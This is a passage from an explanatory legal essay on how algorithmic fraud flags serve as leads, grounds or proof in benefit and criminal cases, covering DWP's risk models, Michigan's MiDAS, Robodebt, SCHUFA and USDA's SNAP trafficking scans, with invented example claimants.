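# AI and Algorithmic Flags as Evidence in Fraud, Benefits and Criminal Cases

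## How a software flag becomes part of a legal case

Public agencies, banks, police forces and examination boards use software to search more records than their staff could read and pick out the few that merit a closer look. A flag is the output that marks a person, transaction or event as suspicious and calls for action. Many flags have no further consequences, but others lead to a stopped benefit, a cancelled visa or an arrest, and a judge or tribunal then has to decide how much weight the flag deserves as evidence. Few legislatures have written rules for this, so judges mostly apply older rules about who must prove an accusation, to what standard, and how much of the accuser's material the accused may see.

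### From data to decision

Anna Reed, an invented claimant, loses her job and claims Universal Credit, Britain's main means-tested benefit for people of working age. Her savings account holds £17,200, but she holds £9,000 of it on trust for her mother. Universal Credit falls as a claimant's capital rises from £6,000 to £16,000, and stops above £16,000. Reed should get a reduced award because only £8,200 is her own, but she would get nothing if the whole balance counted. She explained the trust when she claimed.

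Reed's rent is due before her first payment, so she asks for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, screens such requests with a machine-learning model, a program that learns its scoring formula from the outcomes of past requests. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record of December 2025, the model takes live claim data and returns the probability that the request is fraudulent. This probability is the request's risk score. The system flags requests that score above a threshold, and Reed's score is above the threshold. An official reviews the available information, finds nothing wrong and approves the advance. The money arrives a day late, which is the median delay for flagged requests that staff approve.

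That is the whole chain: data, score, threshold, flag, human action, decision. Nobody disputes the outcome, so no court hears of it.

Some months later Reed's bank flags her too. DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026) sets out how the department can require a bank to search for accounts that receive certain benefits and meet a criterion, such as holding more than £16,000 in total. The bank sends back Reed's details. Her balance serves as the score and the legal capital limit as the threshold, and nobody has calculated a probability. Under the code, a match carries no assumption of wrongdoing, and the department may not decide entitlement automatically on this information alone.

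An official therefore has to check that the account holder is the claimant, and then compare the match with the department's other records. Sullivan, in *Benefits and banks*, an August 2026 article for the charity Child Poverty Action Group, notes that the code mentions capital that the benefit rules disregard, but not money that a claimant, like Reed, holds on trust for somebody else. The legislation also doesn't require the department to make further enquiries. A hurried official could suspend Reed's payments. She cannot appeal against a suspension, but she can plead hardship or seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. If the department ends her award, she can ask it to reconsider and then appeal to a tribunal.

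People can have their claims suspended before that point. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) cites 2022 parliamentary figures on a DWP team that reviews risky claims. 177,638 claims were suspended and 7,221 were reinstated. The figures don't show how many of those claimants had done anything wrong.

Mistakes can enter at every stage. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warns that insufficient, unrelated or bad data make a fraud-detection model less reliable. In Reed's case the bank's data are accurate, but they show whose name is on the account, not whose money is in it. Later in the process, human reviewers may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output. To counter this, DWP mixes control cases in with the high-risk ones and hides both the score and the model's involvement from the reviewing official. This seems sensible, but it means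 that an official who turned Reed down could not tell her, or a tribunal, that a model had selected her case.

Somebody would have to recover that fact from the audit trail, which records the system's inputs, calculations and outputs, and what people did next. The department also retrains the model periodically, so the version that scored Reed may no longer be running by the time of a hearing.

### The kinds of system

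Reed's bank match came from a fixed rule that a person wrote in advance. Anyone with the rule and the data can check the result by hand.

Data matching compares two sets of records about the same person and flags discrepancies. DWP checks claimants' earnings against tax data, and Currie and Spring found that it also uses a credit reference agency to look for claimants' undeclared partners. Common errors include joining the records of two different people and comparing sums that cover different periods.

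Statistical outlier detection measures what is normal in a population and flags whatever lies far from it, so it needs no definition of fraud. A DWP annual report that Currie and Spring quote described algorithms "searching for anomalies in billions of items of data". If Reed's old employer paid her final wages and holiday pay on the same day, her income that month might look very odd without any dishonesty on her part.

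A machine-learned score, like the one on Reed's advance, comes from a model trained on past cases and their outcomes. If officials got some of those cases wrong, the model learns those mistakes too.

Biometric matching software scores how similar a face, voice or fingerprint is to a stored one and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. It could flag Reed if the department compared her photograph with those of other claimants to find people claiming twice. A high similarity score does not necessarily mean that two images probably show the same person. That probability also depends on image quality and the number of faces searched, because a larger set contains more lookalikes.

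Many of the leading court cases concern systems much simpler than modern AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, relied on averaging people's annual income. Labels don't reliably show what kind of system was used. Currie and Spring found "data matching", "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" used interchangeably across DWP's documents and its correspondence with the public. American rule-makers had a similar problem when they proposed a federal rule on "machine-generated evidence". The Washington Legal Foundation objected that the phrase, read literally, covers a computer printout (WLF, 2026).

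Courts ask whether a flag supports the accusation and whether the accused person can test it, regardless of whether it came from a simple rule or a model. A simple rule can be as hard to test as a neural network if the agency keeps it secret. Sullivan reports that the government does not intend to publish the exact criteria it gives to banks. DWP withholds the architecture, version and training data of its advances model. If both were disclosed, Reed could see at once why the bank rule flagged her. To understand a flag from the model, she might need its training data, its test results and an expert, and she might still not get a short explanation.

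### Four roles a flag can play

The least demanding use of a flag is as a lead, which starts an inquiry and proves nothing. Both of Reed's flags began this way. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that staff rejected about 7,000 high-risk advance requests after review over three years, for a direct saving of under £5m. Because an inquiry needs little justification, agencies have reason to describe their software as a source of leads. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and how many of those referrals officials had upheld. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and said that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Four weeks later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) described a trial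 of a model that picks claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. The two statements are consistent if a review is not an investigation, though a claimant who has to produce bank statements may not notice the difference.

A flag can also supply the suspicion that the law requires for a stop, search or arrest. Much British legislation requires "reasonable grounds", while US law requires "reasonable suspicion" for a brief stop and the stricter "probable cause" for an arrest or a full search. Reed would face this only if investigators suspected a crime and wanted, for example, a warrant to search her flat. Judges look at what the officers knew at the time, so a flag that turns out to be wrong may still have justified the search.

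In its third role the flag is evidence of guilt or fraud. Its importance then depends on what other evidence the agency has. In Reed's case the agency has bank statements, so the flag hardly matters. It matters a great deal when there is no other evidence, as when a program's voice match is the only sign that a student cheated in a spoken English test. Agencies are not always careful in moving from suspicion to proof. Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026) reports that the department rescinded almost 200 non-criminal fines from 2023 to 2025, citing procedural errors and "insufficient evidence", though a software flag may not have been what first drew attention to those claimants.

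Finally, the flag can be the decision itself. Section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* lets a computer make a benefit decision if an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers, notes that Parliament passed this section long before AI was in mainstream use, and suggests that it may not cover full automation with little human oversight. The bank-match code rules out an automatic decision for Reed. Other agencies have gone further, including Michigan's unemployment agency, whose software issued findings of fraud.

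One flag may serve several of these roles. Reed's bank match starts as a lead and is later used as evidence at her appeal, where it has to meet a test that nobody applied when it first arrived.

### Proof, evidence and disclosure

Suppose Reed's arrangement with her mother was a spoken promise with no written record. The burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact isn't proved, so if Reed bears it, she loses the argument over the £9,000 because she has no document. In British benefit law, a claimant generally has to prove that she qualifies, while the department has to justify changing an award it has already made. A tribunal may still decide against a claimant who fails to supply information that only she could give.

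The standard of proof is how sure the court must be. In most civil disputes, a fact counts as proved if it is more likely true than not, and English courts apply that test even to allegations of dishonesty. American law has an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", for some serious civil matters. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

What the agency has to prove matters as much as the standard of proof. To reduce Reed's award, the department need only show that she had too much capital. To convict her of fraud, a prosecutor must also prove her state of mind, and a bank balance is no evidence of that. Civil penalties fall between the two, and an agency can impose them without a criminal trial. The 2025 Act that authorises the bank searches also provides for these penalties, and the Cabinet Office's *Public Sector Fraud Authority Civil Penalties Code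 of Practice* (2026) covers their use.

Admissibility is whether a court may consider evidence at all, and weight is how much that evidence counts once it is admitted. The distinction matters most in jury trials, because the judge may keep unreliable evidence from the jurors altogether. The American proposal on machine-generated evidence would have held software to the reliability test that judges already apply to expert witnesses. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the responsible committee sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026.

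Reliability is different from authenticity. A printout is authentic if it came from the system in question, but its contents can still be wrong. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas Law Review*, discusses the criticism that an existing American rule conflates the two.

Disclosure, which American courts call discovery, means giving the other side the information it needs to test the evidence. It is separate from freedom of information, the right of any member of the public to ask for official records. Currie and Spring studied 51 freedom of information requests about DWP's fraud software. The department answered seven in full and 24 in part, and when it withheld material it mostly cited harm to law enforcement. Refusing a freedom of information request does not determine what a judge could order the department to show Reed.

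These rules vary depending on where the case is heard. The table gives the usual position in England, with American differences where they matter.

| | Benefit tribunal | Civil court | Criminal court |
|---|---|---|---|
| At stake | Entitlement, repayment | Money, or the lawfulness of an official act | Conviction and punishment |
| Who decides | A judge, sometimes with expert members | A judge; in the US often a jury | Magistrates, a judge or a jury |
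| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Usually more likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Admissibility | Loose rules; the argument is about weight | Formal rules | The strictest rules |
| Disclosure | The agency supplies its papers; the tribunal can order more | Each side gives the other relevant documents | The prosecution must hand over material that helps the defence |

A tribunal is cheaper and less formal than a court, and its judge can ask questions that an unrepresented claimant would not think of. But it also admits a flag as evidence more easily, often with no expert on either side to explain it.

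### Words for error

The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases in which the suspected wrongdoing actually occurred. People often confuse the two, which tends to hurt the accused. Precision is closer to what a tribunal wants to know, because it describes the people the system has flagged, including Reed. The base rate, which is how common the wrongdoing is in the population screened, links the two measures. Where fraud is rare, a system that flags only a small share of honest people may still flag more honest people than fraudsters.

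The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the flag is if the accusation is true than if it is false. It measures how much the flag adds to the other evidence, whatever the base rate.

All these figures depend on what the flag is supposed to mean. Reed's bank match correctly shows that an account holds over £16,000, but it is a false positive if the flag is meant to indicate overpayment. An agency that counted the match as correct because the balance was right would overstate the flag's precision in detecting overpayments.

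Measuring any of them requires a validation study, which tests the system on cases whose true answers are known. In fraud work, those answers are hard to get. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, compares precision, which it calls the "true discovery rate", between groups. Flags on requests from claimants aged 55 to 65 were 0.58 times as likely to be correct as flags on requests from claimants aged 35 to 44, although the model flagged the older group 2.8 times as often. The department also sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests to look for fraud that the model missed. But the assessment treats a flag as correct whenever an official refused the payment, so if the official had wrongly refused Reed her advance, her flag would still have counted as correct.

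## Automated fraud findings and what counts as a human decision

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could take a case from the first flag to the seizure of a tax refund without anyone at the agency reading the file. By August 2015, when the agency turned off automatic fraud decisions, MiDAS had played a part in more than 67,000 findings of fraud. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against several hundred thousand people in a similar way. Neither program was sophisticated. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in his *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* (2020).

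### How Michigan got from a mismatch to fraud

Michigan pays unemployment benefits by the week, but employers report wages by the quarter. The agency asked employers to break each quarterly total down by week. When an employer didn't, MiDAS divided the total by 13 and assumed the claimant had earned that amount every week, a method called income spreading. Kevin Grifka had earned $9,407.13 in 2015 by the time he lost his job in early February. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that the agency later put his earnings at $723.62 a week for the whole quarter, which is $9,407.13 divided by 13. This made it appear that he had earned wages in every week he claimed for.

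MiDAS flagged the overlap as possible fraud. A former employer could also trigger a case by objecting, for example, that the claimant had resigned rather than been laid off. Judge Alice Batchelder described the system in her partial dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. She wrote that the agency accepted employers' objections without question.

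Next MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Its title referred to "possible ineligibility or disqualification", and the form never used the word "fraud". One question was whether she had intentionally given false information, and MiDAS ignored the answer "no". The other was why she believed she was entitled to benefits, and none of the eight options was that she met the conditions. If she chose "I needed the money", or either of two options about somebody else filing or reporting for her, MiDAS found fraud. Four other options led to a finding of overpayment by mistake. Only "Other" took the case out of the automatic process.

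Failing to answer the questions also led to a finding of fraud. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* (2020). Many never saw the questions. MiDAS searched back six years, so it sent letters to people who had long since found work and moved, or sent them a generic email about an online account they no longer used. Thousands of letters came back undeliverable, and the software kept sending mail to the same addresses.

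Under Michigan law, fraud required an intentional misrepresentation. MiDAS had no programming to determine whether a claimant had lied, so it used an unanswered letter in place of proof of intent.

The finding arrived in separate letters with different case numbers, and the claimant had 30 days to appeal. If the overpayment was $500 or more, the penalty was four times that amount, plus interest at 1% a month. Patti Jo Cahoo, a named plaintiff in the federal litigation, faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties, or $35,475 in all. If a claimant didn't appeal, MiDAS intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency then garnished their wages. Claimants who phoned for an explanation rarely got one. State auditors found that about 90% of more than 260,000 calls in one month of 2014 went unanswered.

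At each stage, a lack of information counted against the claimant. The software filled in weekly wages if the employer didn't provide them, and assigned the claimant a motive if she didn't answer. In effect, this moved the burden of proof to claimants, who often didn't know they had been accused. An appeal did not necessarily move it back. According to Batchelder, claimants arrived at hearings without knowing what they had to disprove, because nobody there could access the records in MiDAS and there were no paper copies.

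### How many findings were wrong

The most quoted figure about MiDAS, a 93% error rate, comes from the state's first review. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency had re-examined 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, upheld the fraud finding in 1,462 and overturned it in 20,965. The 93% therefore covers only the automatic findings that staff had re-examined by then. Later writers have applied it more broadly. *Automated Stategraft*, a case study by Kohl, a lawyer who represented claimants, applies it to more than 60,000 determinations.

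The state finished its review that summer. The unemployment agency's parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, counted 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The computer had resolved 40,195 of them, and reviewers reversed 85% of those. The software had opened the other 22,589 cases and then passed them to investigators, and reviewers reversed 44% of those. Another 4,955 findings had already gone through appeals, which brings the total to 67,739, one fewer than in the state's evidence to the federal court. SBAM, Michigan's small-business association, puts the number of reversals at 43,928.

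| Group of fraud findings | Number examined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic findings re-examined by January 2017 | 22,427 | 93% overturned |
| Final review: resolved by computer | 40,195 | 85% reversed |
| Final review: opened by computer, then passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% reversed |
| Final review: all unappealed findings | 62,784 | 70% reversed |
| Computer findings that claimants appealed, per the state auditor | Not given | 8% affirmed |

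The computer's own findings had a precision of about 15%, but that figure depends on what the reviewers counted as an error. The state said that in most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received money she wasn't entitled to but had not meant to defraud anyone. Such a person could still have to repay the original benefit, though not the penalty. Reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply, so some of those claimants may have committed fraud that the agency had never proved. The reversal rates measure how often the agency lacked grounds for its accusation, which is the more useful figure for a tribunal, but they don't measure how many of the accused were innocent.

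### Averaging a year's income

From 2015, under a scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported to its benefits service, Centrelink, with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, which the tax records didn't show. When the figures differed, the department asked people to explain why, often with payslips from years before. If they didn't reply, or confirmed the annual figure, the system divided that figure evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt.

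Mia Hart, an invented casual worker, earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, a total of A$26,000 over 13 fortnights. She has no work from January to June, claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight and truthfully reports no earnings. In this simplified income test, the first A$100 earned each fortnight doesn't affect the benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 60 cents.

The system divides Hart's earnings of A$26,000 for the year by 26, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight and hidden A$13,000 over her 13 fortnights on benefit. Earnings of A$1,000 would have reduced her fortnightly benefit by 60% of A$900, or A$540, leaving her with A$10. The system therefore calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$540 thirteen times, a debt of A$7,020, when she actually owes nothing.

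Suppose another claimant earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year and concealed it while claiming benefits from January to June. The tax record again shows A$26,000, and the benefit record again shows 13 fortnights with no declared earnings. The calculation again produces A$7,020, but here that figure is correct. Because the two files are identical, the likelihood ratio between the two people is one. The flag gives no reason to think Hart is either the honest claimant or the dishonest one, but her payslips would settle the question immediately.

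Averaging was least accurate for the people it screened. It is accurate when income never varies, but people claim unemployment benefit because they have stopped earning, and many of them go in and out of casual work.

### What the courts held

Australia's Federal Court addressed this problem directly in *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019). Deanna Amato learned of her alleged debt when the government took her tax refund. The government conceded her case before the court heard full argument, and the court declared by consent that averaged tax data could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the money. The reasoning is still hard to fault, and it doesn't depend on automation, because an official who averaged the data by hand would have had no better evidence.

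In the class action that followed, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million, on top of refunds the government had already promised. He recorded that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.7 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. He called the episode a massive failure of public administration, but thought the government had more likely blundered than deliberately broken the law.

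The evidence on that point later changed. Catherine Holmes led a Royal Commission, an inquiry with power to compel testimony, and reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". Holmes also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. The claimants' lawyers went back to court with this material, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

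The main rulings in Michigan were about procedure and money, not whether income spreading could serve as proof. The agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud in December 2014 and demanded $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it accepted that he had been eligible, and it later returned the money. Bauserman and others sued the state for taking their property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard.

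The claimants had six months to sue, but the parties disagreed about when that period began. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) summarises the court's 2019 ruling that the period began when the state first took a claimant's property, not when it sent the notice. The ruling allowed Bauserman's claim to proceed but excluded a fellow plaintiff, and it limited the class to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after March 9, 2015.

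In 2022 the same court held, by four votes to three, that people could claim damages from the state for a breach of Michigan's constitution if no other adequate remedy existed. Two dissenters objected that only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third objected that the majority had replaced an older, stricter test when the plaintiffs hadn't asked it to. That dissenter would have applied the older test and refused damages. The court was ruling on whether the claim could go ahead, so it assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true and did not find that MiDAS had violated anyone's rights.

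Those allegations never went to trial. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement three months later. A court approved it in January 2024 for about 3,000 people, according to Carr in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The state's review had covered 49,910. Many of the others had received refunds, but Kohl writes that the agency still pursued people who had missed the 30-day limit because it regarded their fraud findings as final.

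The federal case went worse for claimants. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit let a due process claim proceed against agency officials based on the allegation that MiDAS cut off benefits without a prior hearing. The next year, Lawson refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone MiDAS had accused, because people had encountered the system at different stages and suffered different harms. By 2023, four individuals remained, with claims against two supervisors.

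Those supervisors claimed qualified immunity, an American doctrine that protects officials from paying damages unless they broke already clearly established law. The Sixth Circuit granted it by two votes to one. The evidence now showed that none of the four plaintiffs had been receiving benefits when MiDAS generated the fraud accusations against them. The agency had sent them notices and offered appeals, then took their money months or years later. The majority held that no earlier case had established that this was unlawful. It declined to decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional, but it harshly criticized the system, writing that it made no sense to let a program make fraud findings that required "assessing a claimant's intent".

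Batchelder would have sent the case to a jury. In her view, the injury happened when MiDAS declared the claimants guilty and imposed the penalty, so an appeal afterwards came too late. Her reading seems closer to what the claimants went through. One discovered her debt on a credit report, and another when the government took her tax refund. But the majority was deciding only what two particular officials should have known.

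The two courts agreed that the harm occurs when the state takes the money. That rule gave Bauserman more time to sue, but it weakened Cahoo's case because the state had given her a theoretical chance to appeal before collecting.

### Testing the reply that staff decide

Agencies criticized for automated fraud findings usually answer that a person makes the final decision. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency gave a version of that answer in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), which describes trained staff investigating and deciding every fraud case since August 2015. In court, the state's witnesses said examiners had taken part well before then.

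The plaintiffs first alleged that almost no human review took place, but later dropped that claim for the weaker one that the review was cursory. The agency estimated that only about 14.8% of the findings potentially came from what its opponents called auto-adjudication. Yet in the final review, the state classed 40,195 of 62,784 findings, or 64%, as resolved by computer. The two figures probably differ because they rest on different definitions. When a claimant had chosen to be contacted by post, a staff member could click a box to record that no reply had arrived, and the software then made a fraud finding overnight. That could be counted as either a staff decision or an automatic one.

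MiDAS recorded each stage of a case and marked a stage "batch" when the software had changed it. A state witness reviewed Kristen Mendyk's file and concluded that an examiner had made the fraud determinations against her. But the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted "batch" beside the changes that took her case from pending to decided to closed. Those changes happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The audit trail was better evidence of how the determinations were made than the witness's opinion. Mendyk did later admit the fraud in a consent judgment and agreed to pay $6,793.70, about a fifth of the $32,748 that the agency had first demanded.

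Even when staff decided a case, they exercised no judgment of their own, because they had to apply the same logic trees as the software. The trees required a finding of fraud when a claimant didn't reply. Lawson therefore let the plaintiffs continue whether or not MiDAS alone had decided their cases.

The agency had considered a different arrangement, proposed by CSG, a consulting firm that advised on the project. MiDAS would have recommended decisions for examiners to review, and only examiners who disagreed with a recommendation would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also wanted to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". A person would formally have decided every case, but disagreeing with the computer would have meant extra work and having to persuade a manager.

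The state's own figures suggest that involving investigators reduced errors, but not by enough. Reviewers reversed 44% of the findings that had passed through an investigator, compared with 85% of findings made by the computer alone. The comparison is imperfect because investigators may have received the harder or more serious cases. Still, a 44% error rate is terrible for fraud accusations that a person had handled.

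Michigan has since changed who can find fraud and what evidence is required. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act* (1936), as amended, bars the agency from finding fraud "solely on a computer-identified discrepancy" and requires an employee to examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was intentional. The agency also needs the employer's weekly wage figures before it can establish fraud from unreported earnings, and the standard penalty has fallen to the amount of the overpayment. In a lawsuit settlement, the agency agreed to keep delaying collection while an appeal is pending, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The requirement for weekly wages may do more good than the requirement for a human, because so many of the accusations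 rested on guesses about weekly earnings.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Organisations may make such decisions only under certain exceptions, such as explicit consent or authorisation by law. An obvious way around the restriction is to have a person sign off on the result.

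The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that route in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA replied that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

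The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap. The lender could say that a human had made the decision and that it didn't know how the score worked. SCHUFA knew how the score worked, but could say that it hadn't made the decision.

A company that sells fraud scores to insurers or public bodies seems to be in much the same position as SCHUFA, though the court ruled only on credit scores. On this approach, an official's power to disagree with the flag isn't enough, and a court would want to know how often officials use it. The ruling doesn't ban scoring, and it doesn't settle whether a score is accurate or what it proves.

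A 98% agreement rate could mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping the flags or that the flags are very accurate. An agency that wants to rely on its human reviewers therefore also needs evidence of what they do when the software is wrong.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked for that kind of evidence in April 2023, in a case about drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber's software flagged suspicious behaviour, such as signs that a driver had manipulated the app. The company said that a specialist team then investigated and that accounts were closed only if two employees agreed. A lower court had accepted this account in 2021, but the appeal judges did not. Uber hadn't shown what its employees' review involved or what qualified them to do it, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before dismissing them. The judges concluded that the human involvement was little more than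 symbolic.

Sign-off by two people was therefore not enough to make the decision a human one. The judges expected Uber to prove that the review had substance, which seems right, since a dismissed driver cannot know what happened inside the company. But the drivers were using data protection law to obtain an explanation, and the court did not decide whether they had committed fraud.

### What experiments show about reviewers

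Some of the reasons to be suspicious of human review come from psychology. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Some had only their instruments, which were always correct. The others also had a computer aid that was very reliable but occasionally failed. On the events the aid failed to announce, students without it responded correctly 97% of the time, and students with it 59%. When the aid gave wrong instructions that the instruments contradicted, students followed them about 65% of the time.

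These were students in a laboratory, but professionals are vulnerable too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. With correct suggestions, radiologists at every experience level got about 80% of scans right. With wrong ones, the least experienced got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

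Evidence from public administration suggests that people do not trust machines more than they trust each other. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants followed advice from an algorithm no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them warier than usual.

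These results are compatible, because an official may defer to a computer no more than to a respected colleague and still defer too much to both. None of the experiments followed fraud investigators through real cases, where the reviewer has a backlog, a manager with targets and perhaps a claimant who hasn't replied. Those conditions are unlikely to make people more careful.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) draws a harsher conclusion from this research. It examines 41 policies and argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. It considers weak review worse than none, because it makes a bad system look respectable and gives the agency a junior employee to blame. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting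 the algorithm. This may be too pessimistic about review in general, since an investigator who phones an employer and asks for weekly wages can catch the mistake that MiDAS made. But that investigator is collecting new evidence rather than checking a machine's answer on a screen.

### The current British rule

Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU and rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, the law has treated a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using software to evaluate things like a person's reliability or finances. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, but the Act sets no minimum for the time, expertise or evidence a reviewer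 needs.

The Act is looser than the EU rule because it generally permits significant automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. But organisations must tell people about such decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. An agency can avoid these duties by claiming that its staff were meaningfully involved in a decision, which gives it a reason to exaggerate their role.

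The case of Anna Reed, the benefit claimant whose savings included £9,000 held on trust for her mother, shows where the line between an automated and a human decision might fall. Her bank match reaches an official at the Department for Work and Pensions. If the official sees a balance above £16,000 and suspends her payments, a person has acted but added nothing to the bank's search. If the official opens her claim, finds the explanation she gave at the start and asks her for evidence of the trust, the decision will be based on information the flag didn't contain.

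## Transaction patterns as proof when the accused store must disprove them

Michigan's software in effect made claimants disprove fraud, though no law required them to. American courts explicitly place that burden on food stores accused of buying customers' food benefits for cash. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) looks for this fraud by screening card payments for unusual patterns. It can permanently ban a store based on those patterns, and an owner who challenges the ban in court must prove that the sales were genuine.

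### From a card payment to a permanent ban

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, gives low-income households a monthly allowance on a payment card. An authorised store may accept the card only for eligible food, which excludes alcohol, hot meals and household goods. Exchanging benefits for anything else is trafficking. For example, a shopkeeper might charge $100 to a card without selling any groceries, give the customer $50 in cash and keep the rest. USDA estimated that trafficking totalled about $1.27 billion a year between 2015 and 2017, according to Judge Grasz (2023), in *Euclid Market Inc. v. United States of America*.

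Each payment by electronic benefit transfer (EBT) card leaves a record of the household, store, date, time and amount, but not of what the customer bought. Every month, a program called the Anti-Fraud Locator using EBT Retailer Transactions (ALERT) scans these records for set patterns. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri described three of the scans in an earlier ruling in the same case, *Euclid Market Inc. v. United States of America* (2021). Scan A finds large numbers of sales that end in the same number of cents. Scan B2 finds repeated sales to one household within a set time, and Scan F finds sales that look too large for the store's size and stock. ALERT also ranks stores by how likely they are to be breaking the rules and produces a watch list.

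Staff screen the watch list and refer some stores to a section chief, who assigns a specialist. A contractor may then visit to measure the floor, photograph the shelves and count the cash registers and shopping baskets. The specialist compares the store's sales with those of similar stores nearby. If the specialist recommends action, the section chief can send a charge letter listing the suspect transactions. Owners have 10 days to answer, though they can ask for more time, according to The Intercept's *How an Algorithm Kicks Small Businesses Out of the Food Stamps Program*. An owner who fails to persuade the section chief can ask for an administrative review and then sue.

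Congress approved this use of the data in Section 2021 of Title 7 of the U.S. Code, which lets the department base a finding on store visits, inconsistent redemption data or "a transaction report under an electronic benefit transfer system". A first finding of trafficking carries a permanent ban. The department may impose a fine instead only if the store already had an effective policy to prevent violations.

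A ban can take effect years before a judge rules on it. Central Market, a South Asian grocery in Winooski, Vermont, lost its authorisation in May 2016, and its owners got a court ruling in July 2019.

### A fresh hearing with the burden on the store

The statute gives an owner who sues a trial de novo, in which the judge decides the matter afresh, gives no weight to the department's finding, and can consider evidence the department never saw. But the statute doesn't specify who bears the burden of proof. In *Irobe v. United States Department of Agriculture*, Judge Selya (2018) placed it on the store, as every federal appeals court to address the question had done.

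Selya started from the ordinary rule that whoever brings a lawsuit must prove it. He also reasoned that a store is in the best position to show what happens on its premises, and that it will keep better records if it knows it may need them. He thought stores would benefit from keeping poor records if the department had to prove trafficking.

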